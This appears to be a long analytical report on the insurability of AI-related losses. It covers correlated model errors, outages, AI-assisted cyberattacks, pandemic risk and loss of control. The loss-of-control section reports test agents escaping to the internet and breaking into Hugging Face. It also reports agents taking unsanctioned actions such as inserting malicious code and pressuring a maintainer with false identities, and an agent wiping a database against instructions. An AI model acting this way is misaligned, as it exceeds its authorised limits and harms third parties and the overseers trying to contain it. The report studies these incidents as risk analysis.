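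Other measures give a different leader or a less concentrated market. Among 162 companies that named their main platform for running AI agents, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from dozens of developers, models with downloadable weights handled 78 percent of the text and other data in late November 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter's customers probably use a wider range of models than most businesses do, because they chose a service designed to offer many. An insurer would want to know how much valuable work depends on each model, which neither spending nor volume measures.

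A developer can't break every copy of a downloadable model with a bad update, but all copies share the flaws in the original file. The market for these models is also concentrated. 岳 reports Menlo figures in which Kimi, a family of Chinese models, accounts for 61 percent of spending on open models.

A provider's market share is only the starting point for estimating a loss, because most faults harm only some of the customers exposed to them. If 55 percent of the 10,000 firms in the pool rely on one provider, and a fault costs one in ten of those firms $1 million, the total is

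10,000 × 0.55 × 0.1 × $1 million = $550 million.

That is more than five years of expected claims, although far less than $10 billion.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spreading customers across providers protects an insurer only if the providers' models fail at different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions) and 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33 percent and 13 percent.

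Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so better models may be less diverse.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the simulation measures how much the models agree more than how often they are wrong. Still, it suggests how one biased judgment could lead to claims against many employers that had bought different models.

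Newer experiments test larger groups of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula that reduced 10,000 policies to 99, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average.

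Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together, the same difficulty as in the two insurance pools with a correlation of 0.01.

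Choosing models from different families seems to help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families to see how often two models accept the same false statement. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity, using two methods. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose slightly.

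The overlap changes so little because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false statements. Both would accept the same false statement 4 percent of the time if their errors were independent, 8.2 percent at a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8 percent at 0.36. A more accurate model may therefore be a better backup than one from a different family.

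The experiments don't measure the *r* an insurer needs, which is the correlation between two firms' yearly losses. Every model in them answered the same questions, whereas businesses ask different questions, check some of the answers and lose money on only a few of the mistakes. So *r* could be far below 0.39, but even an *r* of 0.01 would remove most of the benefit of a large pool.

### CrowdStrike

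On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers. About 8.5 million devices crashed and kept crashing when they restarted, according to *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted hospitals, banks and at least one emergency phone line.

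Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It estimates that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. For all companies worldwide, the risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put them at $300 million to $1 billion, as Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike outage* reports. Fitch, a rating agency, gave a preliminary estimate of roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. If Parametrix's loss figure is right, insurers paid for less than a third of the damage on every estimate except Fitch's.

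The terms of the policies explain much of the gap. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of four to twelve hours, and CrowdStrike published a fix within twelve hours. Some policies cover only malicious acts, so they did not cover this outage. Large companies also had high deductibles, and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost them. Nor could companies easily recover their losses by suing CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million, but CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million.

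The outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 but fewer than 1 percent of the companies worldwide that had cyber insurance, so it was less widespread than the news suggested. Healthcare and banking earned 20 percent of the Fortune 500's revenue but suffered 57 percent of its losses, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, concludes that insurers can reduce accumulation risk by covering a mix of industries, suppliers and company sizes.

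A year after the CrowdStrike outage, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that its financial effect had been negligible, but they also called it a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). In 2025, a ransomware attack on a system called MUSE disrupted airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. S&P Global (2025) explains that insurers watch such attacks closely because one supplier's outage can bring modest claims to dozens of insurers.

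Sceptics can fairly point out that the private market withstood a global single-point failure. This is good evidence that insurers can stay solvent. But the market survived partly by not covering most of the loss, so its survival is poor evidence that victims will recover their money.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a single point of failure that was less visible than an outage. The update made the model excessively flattering, which could reinforce a user's delusions. For the week or so before OpenAI withdrew it, the service kept running but gave many people worse answers.

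A faulty update like this is hard for an insurer to handle. An airline knows within minutes that its computers have stopped, but a family may take months to connect a relative's breakdown with a chatbot, and would then have to prove that the update caused it. Because there is no outage, a business that switches to another provider during outages would have no reason to switch, and an insurer that excludes outages at model providers might still have to pay.

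The quick withdrawal probably limited the harm. If OpenAI had left the update in place for a year, users would have had about fifty times as many conversations with the updated model.

### The scenarios that insurers use

Insurers prepare for rare disasters by modelling specific events and estimating what each would cost them. This practice is well developed for conventional cyber losses. CyberCube classed the CrowdStrike outage as a loss expected once every two to six years. Its scenarios for a one-in-200-year event reach 234 percent of the industry's yearly premiums, or about $35 billion on premiums of $15 billion. Leading insurers hold capital against losses of this kind. Insurers have also modelled failures of the large cloud companies for years, and such a failure is one way many AI agents could stop at once.

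Scenarios for AI itself are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging risk modelling firms to begin work on them, as a committee of the British House of Commons had urged earlier. A useful scenario would define the event, trace how losses spread from one company to another, and estimate the size of loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. That requires knowing how many AI agents depend on the same providers, clouds and data sources, and nobody tracks this systematically.

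Trout's report gives a rough worst case in which a disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. The rest of the loss would come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses abandoning AI and investors pulling out. The estimate includes no specific cause or probability, so an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium.

Insurers can sometimes price a disaster even when data are scarce. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating accidents with remarkable accuracy, probably because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. But the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, while CSIS points out that a foundation model is part of millions of business processes. An insurer can therefore inspect the model far more easily than everything that depends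 on it.

### Backups, patches and exclusions

Businesses and insurers already have some protection. Most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup with another provider ready for immediate use. Each provider also offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Backups should work well when one provider goes offline, but less well against mistakes that many models share.

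A large outage could also overload the backup providers. If Anthropic's models became unavailable, customers responsible for 55 percent of spending would turn to providers that now receive the other 45 percent. Those providers would need to handle more than twice their current business, if spending is a fair guide to demand. Cloud companies have a good record of withstanding such shocks, but Trout and colleagues think model providers do not yet have one.

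Fast patching shortens the life of many faults. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden defect is less likely than asbestos to produce claims for decades. But frequent updates can also spread faults quickly. CrowdStrike's outage and GPT-4o's flattery both began with an update. Attackers have also become faster. Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026.

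Insurers protect themselves mainly by setting low limits and excluding large failures at a model provider. To enforce such an exclusion, an insurer needs records showing whether the provider or the customer caused the loss, and many customers may not keep them. If the exclusion holds, the customer bears the loss and may recover no more than a year's fees from the provider.

### Uninsurable or only dearer

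Correlation also raises the price of insuring the pool of 10,000 firms. Suppose there are no running costs and investors want an extra 5 percent a year on the capital an insurer holds above its expected claims. The insurer wants enough capital to survive all but the rarest bad years, and to survive a shared fault if it covers one.

| How the losses are related | Capital above expected claims | Yearly premium per firm |
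|---|---|---|
| Independent | $30 million | $10,150 |
| A 2 percent chance of loss in half of all years, none in the rest | $150 million | $10,750 |
| Independent, except that one fault in 10,000 years hits every firm | $9.9 billion | $59,500 |
| The same, but the policy excludes that fault | $30 million | $10,050 |

Ordinary swings between good and bad years raise the premium by about 6 percent. The shared fault multiplies it almost sixfold, although it adds only $100 per firm to average losses. Nearly all of the increase pays for capital that the insurer will probably never use. An insurer that excludes the fault can charge much less, so the exclusions of 2026 are a reasonable commercial choice even if such a fault is very unlikely.

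The $59,500 figure is also too high, because it rests on the assumption that the $9.9 billion backs nothing else. Sharing that capital with hurricane or earthquake cover would lower the premium. The saving would be smaller if the capital also backed cyber policies, since a failure at a cloud company could cause AI and cyber claims at the same time. The $35 billion cyber scenarios indicate that the market already prepares for correlated losses larger than $10 billion.

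Correlation therefore makes AI more expensive to insure, but still insurable, for events costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Insurers would first have to find out which models their customers depend on, limit how many customers they cover who depend on the same model, and charge for the remaining risk. Few insurers appear to do this yet, so a business in 2026 may be unable to buy this cover even where a workable price exists. There is not enough insurance capital to cover much larger events, even with better information about customers.

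## Misuse at scale

An attacker can hit thousands of businesses at once by searching for a weakness they share, whereas a software fault does so only by bad luck. People might use AI to carry out many ordinary attacks, each costing its victim thousands or millions of dollars, or a few people might use it to cause one enormous disaster, such as a pandemic. Insurers have long experience of ordinary crime, but they have mostly refused to cover pandemics.

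### Why attackers are harder to insure than accidents

Insurers readily cover deliberate harm as long as someone other than the customer commits it. A burglary is as much a matter of chance to a shopkeeper as a fire is. Theft insurance works well because a burglar can rob only one shop at a time, so losses at different shops are largely independent.

Computer crime is less predictable than motor accidents. Attackers can strike many victims in the same week, and they adapt to better defences, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. Premiums also have no effect on attackers, whereas a motor insurer's discounts give drivers a reason to prevent accidents. A cyber insurer can reward a company for securing its systems, but the attacker may then move on to a company with weaker defences, so one customer's precautions can increase another's risk. Suing the attacker seldom helps, because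 criminals are hard to find and usually can't pay damages.

AI changes criminals' costs. An attack is profitable on average if its chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than its cost. To use invented figures, an attack that costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success is worthwhile only against victims who would yield more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $10, victims who would yield just over $1,000 become worth attacking. Small businesses that criminals used to ignore can therefore become targets without any change in their own behaviour, and an insurer that set their premiums from past claims would have charged too little.

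Insurance could encourage some attacks. Ransomware criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that some of these criminals used stolen insurance policies to decide how much to demand, but that it was an overstatement to say they deliberately target insured companies.

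### The attacks of autumn 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues say can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human help. Two months later the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then released security fixes at record rates. But in late September Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

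By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the rise to automated tools combined with cheap, capable open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations worldwide since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the people responsible. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated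 AI tools. Neither agency gave enough information to estimate the cost. Several large technology outages also disrupted American services that autumn, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

Japan has better figures, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access:

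| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the rate from April to June. The counts are preliminary and leave out industries that report to other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications. They also cover all unauthorised access, with or without AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI is thought to have helped in many of the attacks, but gives no number. The timing fits the British and American warnings, so AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

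The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, this one attack would produce more reports than the table contains. A private survey found 52 breaches at providers of cloud-based business services in November, about a fifth of all the breaches it counted. Until the summer it had found fewer than ten a month.

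This makes the surge more worrying for insurers, because an attack on one supplier with 2,000 customers creates accumulation risk, while 2,000 unrelated break-ins would be expensive but fairly easy to pool. Only 41 of the 2,094 breach reports, or 2 percent, involved more than a million people each, but they account for at least 95 million of the roughly 260 million personal records leaked since April, or more than a third.

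### What cyber insurers paid and changed

In September, the credit rating agency Moody's observed that cyber insurance premiums were falling even as AI attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). By mid-November, however, businesses were notifying the insurance broker Marsh of more incidents (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*). The cyber insurer Coalition was also warning by then that AI attacks could push up both claims and premiums as financial fraud becomes more frequent (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*).

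Attacks in such numbers can also make each breach more expensive. Cyber insurers rely on specialist firms to find and remove intruders and restore customers' systems. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that the Israeli firm Sygnia reached capacity in late October and that other firms were turning victims away too. A company that has to wait for help may stay closed longer and lose more money, even if the attack on it was unrelated to the others.

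It is hard to establish how much insurers have paid for AI-assisted attacks. Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, reported in November that confirmed losses related to AI remained relatively low. AI came second in its annual ranking of the risks that worry businesses but was not among the top 20 causes of claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) explains that insurers record many of these losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most are not yet equipped to track AI's role. Michael Daum of Allianz called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is his judgment, and an insurer has some interest in customers worrying about risk. In any case, a cyber insurer usually owes the same amount for a break-in whether or not the intruder used AI.

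A sudden increase in ordinary attacks threatens insurers mainly because prices take time to adjust. In the pool of 10,000 firms, suppose that attacks raise each firm's yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 1 to 9 percent just after the insurer has sold a year's policies at $10,150 each. Expected claims rise from $100 million to $900 million, but the insurer has only about $130 million in premiums and reserves, so it fails. An insurer that sets its prices afterwards faces a simpler problem. If the losses are independent, their standard deviation is

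√(10,000 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 29 claims,

or about 3 percent of expected claims, compared with 10 percent before the increase. The risk is more predictable than it was, but each firm now has to pay more than $90,000, and many small firms could not afford that.

### Ransomware and the case for ordinary precautions

Insurers have already survived one rapid increase in cybercrime. Ransomware spread quickly around 2020, and American insurers' direct losses on standalone cyber policies rose to 73 percent of premiums that year, from an average of 42 percent over the previous five, according to the rating agency Fitch. Insurers responded by raising prices, and Marsh reported an average increase of 130 percent in the United States in the last quarter of 2021. They also began to require precautions such as a second proof of identity when employees log in. By 2022 losses had fallen back to a little over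 40 percent of premiums. Most cyber policies last only a year, which let insurers change their terms before the losses became unmanageable.

Sceptics can expect the same to happen with AI-assisted attacks, and the NCSC's findings support them. None of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting in autumn 2026 were new. The agency said good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The automated tools were also easy to detect because they generated so much activity. If ordinary precautions stop most attacks, an insurer can make those precautions a condition of cover, much as fire insurers did with building codes.

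However, the finding describes only the attacks the agency had seen by 24 November, and one week later it published a more urgent warning, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Good practice also helps only organisations that follow it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to old weaknesses, and expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on AI favouring defenders. Even if Chismon is right, they could still be right over a longer period.

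A company's own precautions also do little to protect it from attacks on its suppliers. The 2,200 companies affected by the attack on KARTE could have followed every recommendation themselves and still lost their customers' data.

### NotPetya and Merck

A cyberattack can spread far beyond its intended targets. On 27 June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya struck organisations in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until almost eight months after the attack.

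Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered every risk they did not specifically exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges read the exclusion as applying only to conventional military action, not to a cyberattack on a drug company far from any fighting. The trial judge noted that insurers had known about cyberattacks by states for years without changing the wording. The remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

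Property Claim Services, which collects data on large insurance losses, put the insured cost of the NotPetya cyberattack at about $3 billion. It attributed roughly 90 percent of that to silent coverage, meaning policies that insurers had not designed for cyber risk. Insurers could absorb the loss, and they then rewrote their policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required separate cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Even so, according to Recamara, unpriced cyber risk was building up again in property and liability policies by September 2026.

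The new exclusions may be hard to apply to AI-assisted attacks. Martin reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same automated attack tool. To rely on an exclusion, an insurer then needs evidence of who used the tool, and a victim could wait months to learn whether it is covered.

NotPetya is often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, but it cost about a fifth of the $50 billion threshold for a societal-scale catastrophe. It gives some support to both sides of the debate, since private insurers survived a worldwide attack, but the victims bore most of the cost and the largest claim took more than six years to resolve.

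### Forecasts of an AI-assisted pandemic

Some researchers worry that AI could give a malicious person the expertise to start a pandemic. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The survey, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, asked how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000, and how AI would change that likelihood.

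The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year without further advances in AI, and at 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that a leading model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert also thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring the chance back down to 0.4 percent.

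Over ten years, a constant yearly chance of 0.3 percent gives about a 3 percent chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5 percent gives about 14 percent. But the forecasts are informed opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates without a record of similar events applies to them. Another reason for caution is that the experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress, though this doesn't show whether they overestimated or underestimated the harm that would follow.

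Performing well on a test is also different from helping someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the full set of laboratory tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

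The trial is the best evidence for the sceptics' view that practical skill is a serious obstacle. The view also has some historical support, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s. But by December 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, and AI had advanced greatly. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training and might lack only expert advice.

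### COVID-19 as a measure of uninsured loss

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States at about $16 trillion, or roughly $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion. The rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting damage to health and worse mental health. The total is only a rough guide because they wrote in October 2020 and had to forecast much of it.

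Insurers paid for very little of the economic loss from COVID-19. Many American property policies had excluded losses from viruses since 2006, after the SARS outbreak. Other policies covered lost business only after physical damage, and most American courts decided that closing a restaurant to stop an infection did not qualify. In January 2021, however, the UK Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of businesses whose policies covered disease or the closure of their premises. The ruling potentially affected about 370,000 policyholders.

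Broader cover would have bankrupted much of the industry. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated in April 2020 that businesses with up to 100 employees were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. American property and casualty insurers held about $800 billion in capital, which also had to back every home and car policy in the country. At that rate, paying these small businesses alone would have used up that capital in two to three months. The association was campaigning against proposals to make insurers pay, so it had a reason to emphasise high figures.

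The Geneva Association made a similar calculation for the world in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (2020). It put the expected loss of output in 2020 at $4.5 trillion, while insurers collected about $30 billion a year for covering interrupted business. They would have needed to save every dollar of those premiums for

$4.5 trillion / $30 billion = 150 years.

Pooling fails here because a pandemic closes businesses across industries and countries at once, leaving no unaffected group whose premiums can pay for the rest. Insurers can still cover a few customers, but not every restaurant and hotel. Wimbledon had reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic cover since SARS, and received around $140 million when the organisers cancelled the 2020 tournament. In the United States, the government instead lent about $800 billion through its Paycheck Protection Program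 and later forgave most of the loans.

Sceptics can reply that natural pandemics pose the same problem. Governments need vaccines, disease surveillance and emergency money for those anyway, and the same preparations would limit the damage from a deliberate outbreak. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience and is a good reason not to rely only on controlling AI. But better preparation doesn't make the remaining loss insurable or give AI developers an incentive to make an attack less likely.

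Cutler and Summers valued each life at $7 million, which makes 100,000 deaths a $700 billion loss, fourteen times the threshold for a societal-scale catastrophe. If the median expert is right that screening and safeguards would cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, they would prevent an average of about $7.7 billion in losses a year. Insurers that cover fires demand sprinklers because they have to pay for the damage, but insurers that exclude pandemics would save nothing from these measures and so have no financial reason to demand them.

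## Loss of control

AI systems that act beyond what their operators authorised can cause damage nobody intended, unlike ransomware and engineered pandemics, which require someone who wants to do harm. These unintended losses range from small ones that resemble industrial accidents, some of which existing insurance may already cover, to human extinction.

### Definitions and grades

Experts disagree about how serious a situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, it is enough that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit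 instructions to change nothing. That meets the EU definition but not the stricter one, because people easily regained control. Analysts using different definitions could therefore count many cases or none in the same year.

Separating three grades avoids some of this confusion:

- Contained breach: an agent exceeds its permissions, and someone stops it before it does much damage.
- Delayed containment: an agent causes wide damage before anyone stops it.
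- Permanent loss of control: nobody can stop it.

Only permanent loss of control clearly meets the stricter definition.

Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research use a similar scale. They separate minor deviations from serious events at $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from one that American officials used for cyberattacks of national significance. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 publications, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. The estimates range from $30 billion to about $550 trillion. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, perhaps partly because its cost is simpler to calculate.

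Even the cheapest of these scenarios costs about twenty times the $1.4 billion threshold, so they are little help to an insurer pricing small events, the only kind on the public record so far.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They reached the open internet against the company's intentions and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident and concluded that the agents had gone to extreme lengths to do well on the test. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology:

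| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in an earlier run of the test, and staff advise that the run can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline, then resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
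| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

The damage appears to have been modest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators. Cyber insurers regularly pay these ordinary costs of a break-in.

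A court could probably deal with the case too. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A negligence claim doesn't require intent. It would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the warnings of 27 June and 5 July would be important evidence. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

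It is less clear who stopped the agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the intruder from its systems, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped significantly by 12 July. Many of the test runs had ended by then, and the agents had found little that was useful to them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after the event, so it did not deliberately cause the drop. The length of the test runs therefore limited the harm, but OpenAI had not designed it for this purpose.

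### The British test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents running on seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of the runs, or 8 percent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

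The rate of unsanctioned actions varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). An insurer that treated AI agents as a single class of risk would misprice both models.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that the public versions have. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so they are not independent observations. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

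AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Other records suggest that contained breaches are fairly common in testing. A May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

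Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of those records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had overlooked a set of tests that included one of the four cases.

### What fails at each grade

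Berliner's criteria, together with the independence of losses that Leung and colleagues add, give different results for the three grades:

| Condition | Contained breach | Delayed containment | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer can pay the largest possible loss | Yes | Only up to the low tens of billions | No |
| Past cases allow an estimate of the rate | Barely | No | No |
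| The insurer knows nearly as much as the developer | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Losses at different customers are independent | Partly | Often not | No |
| Someone remains to claim and someone to pay | Yes | Yes | Not after extinction |

The main difficulty in insuring a contained breach is getting information about it. Outsiders learned of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic largely because the companies investigated and disclosed them, and a developer can miss cases even when it is looking for them, as Anthropic did in its first search. An insurer might also dispute whether a loss was accidental if the developer had continued a test after a warning. Neither difficulty is unique to AI, and an insurer could respond by inspecting developers, requiring them to report incidents and setting a low policy limit.

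For delayed containment, the cost depends heavily on whether the damage grows while the agent is free. OpenAI began containment 12 days after its agents reached the internet. If an agent caused $1 million of damage every day, 12 days would cost $12 million. If the total started at $1 million and doubled every day, it would reach

$1 million × 2^12 ≈ $4.1 billion

after 12 days, and would pass the $50 billion line for a societal-scale catastrophe before day 16. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the damage at Hugging Face grew in this way. But the example shows why an insurer would care more about how quickly a developer detects a breach than about the size of past losses.

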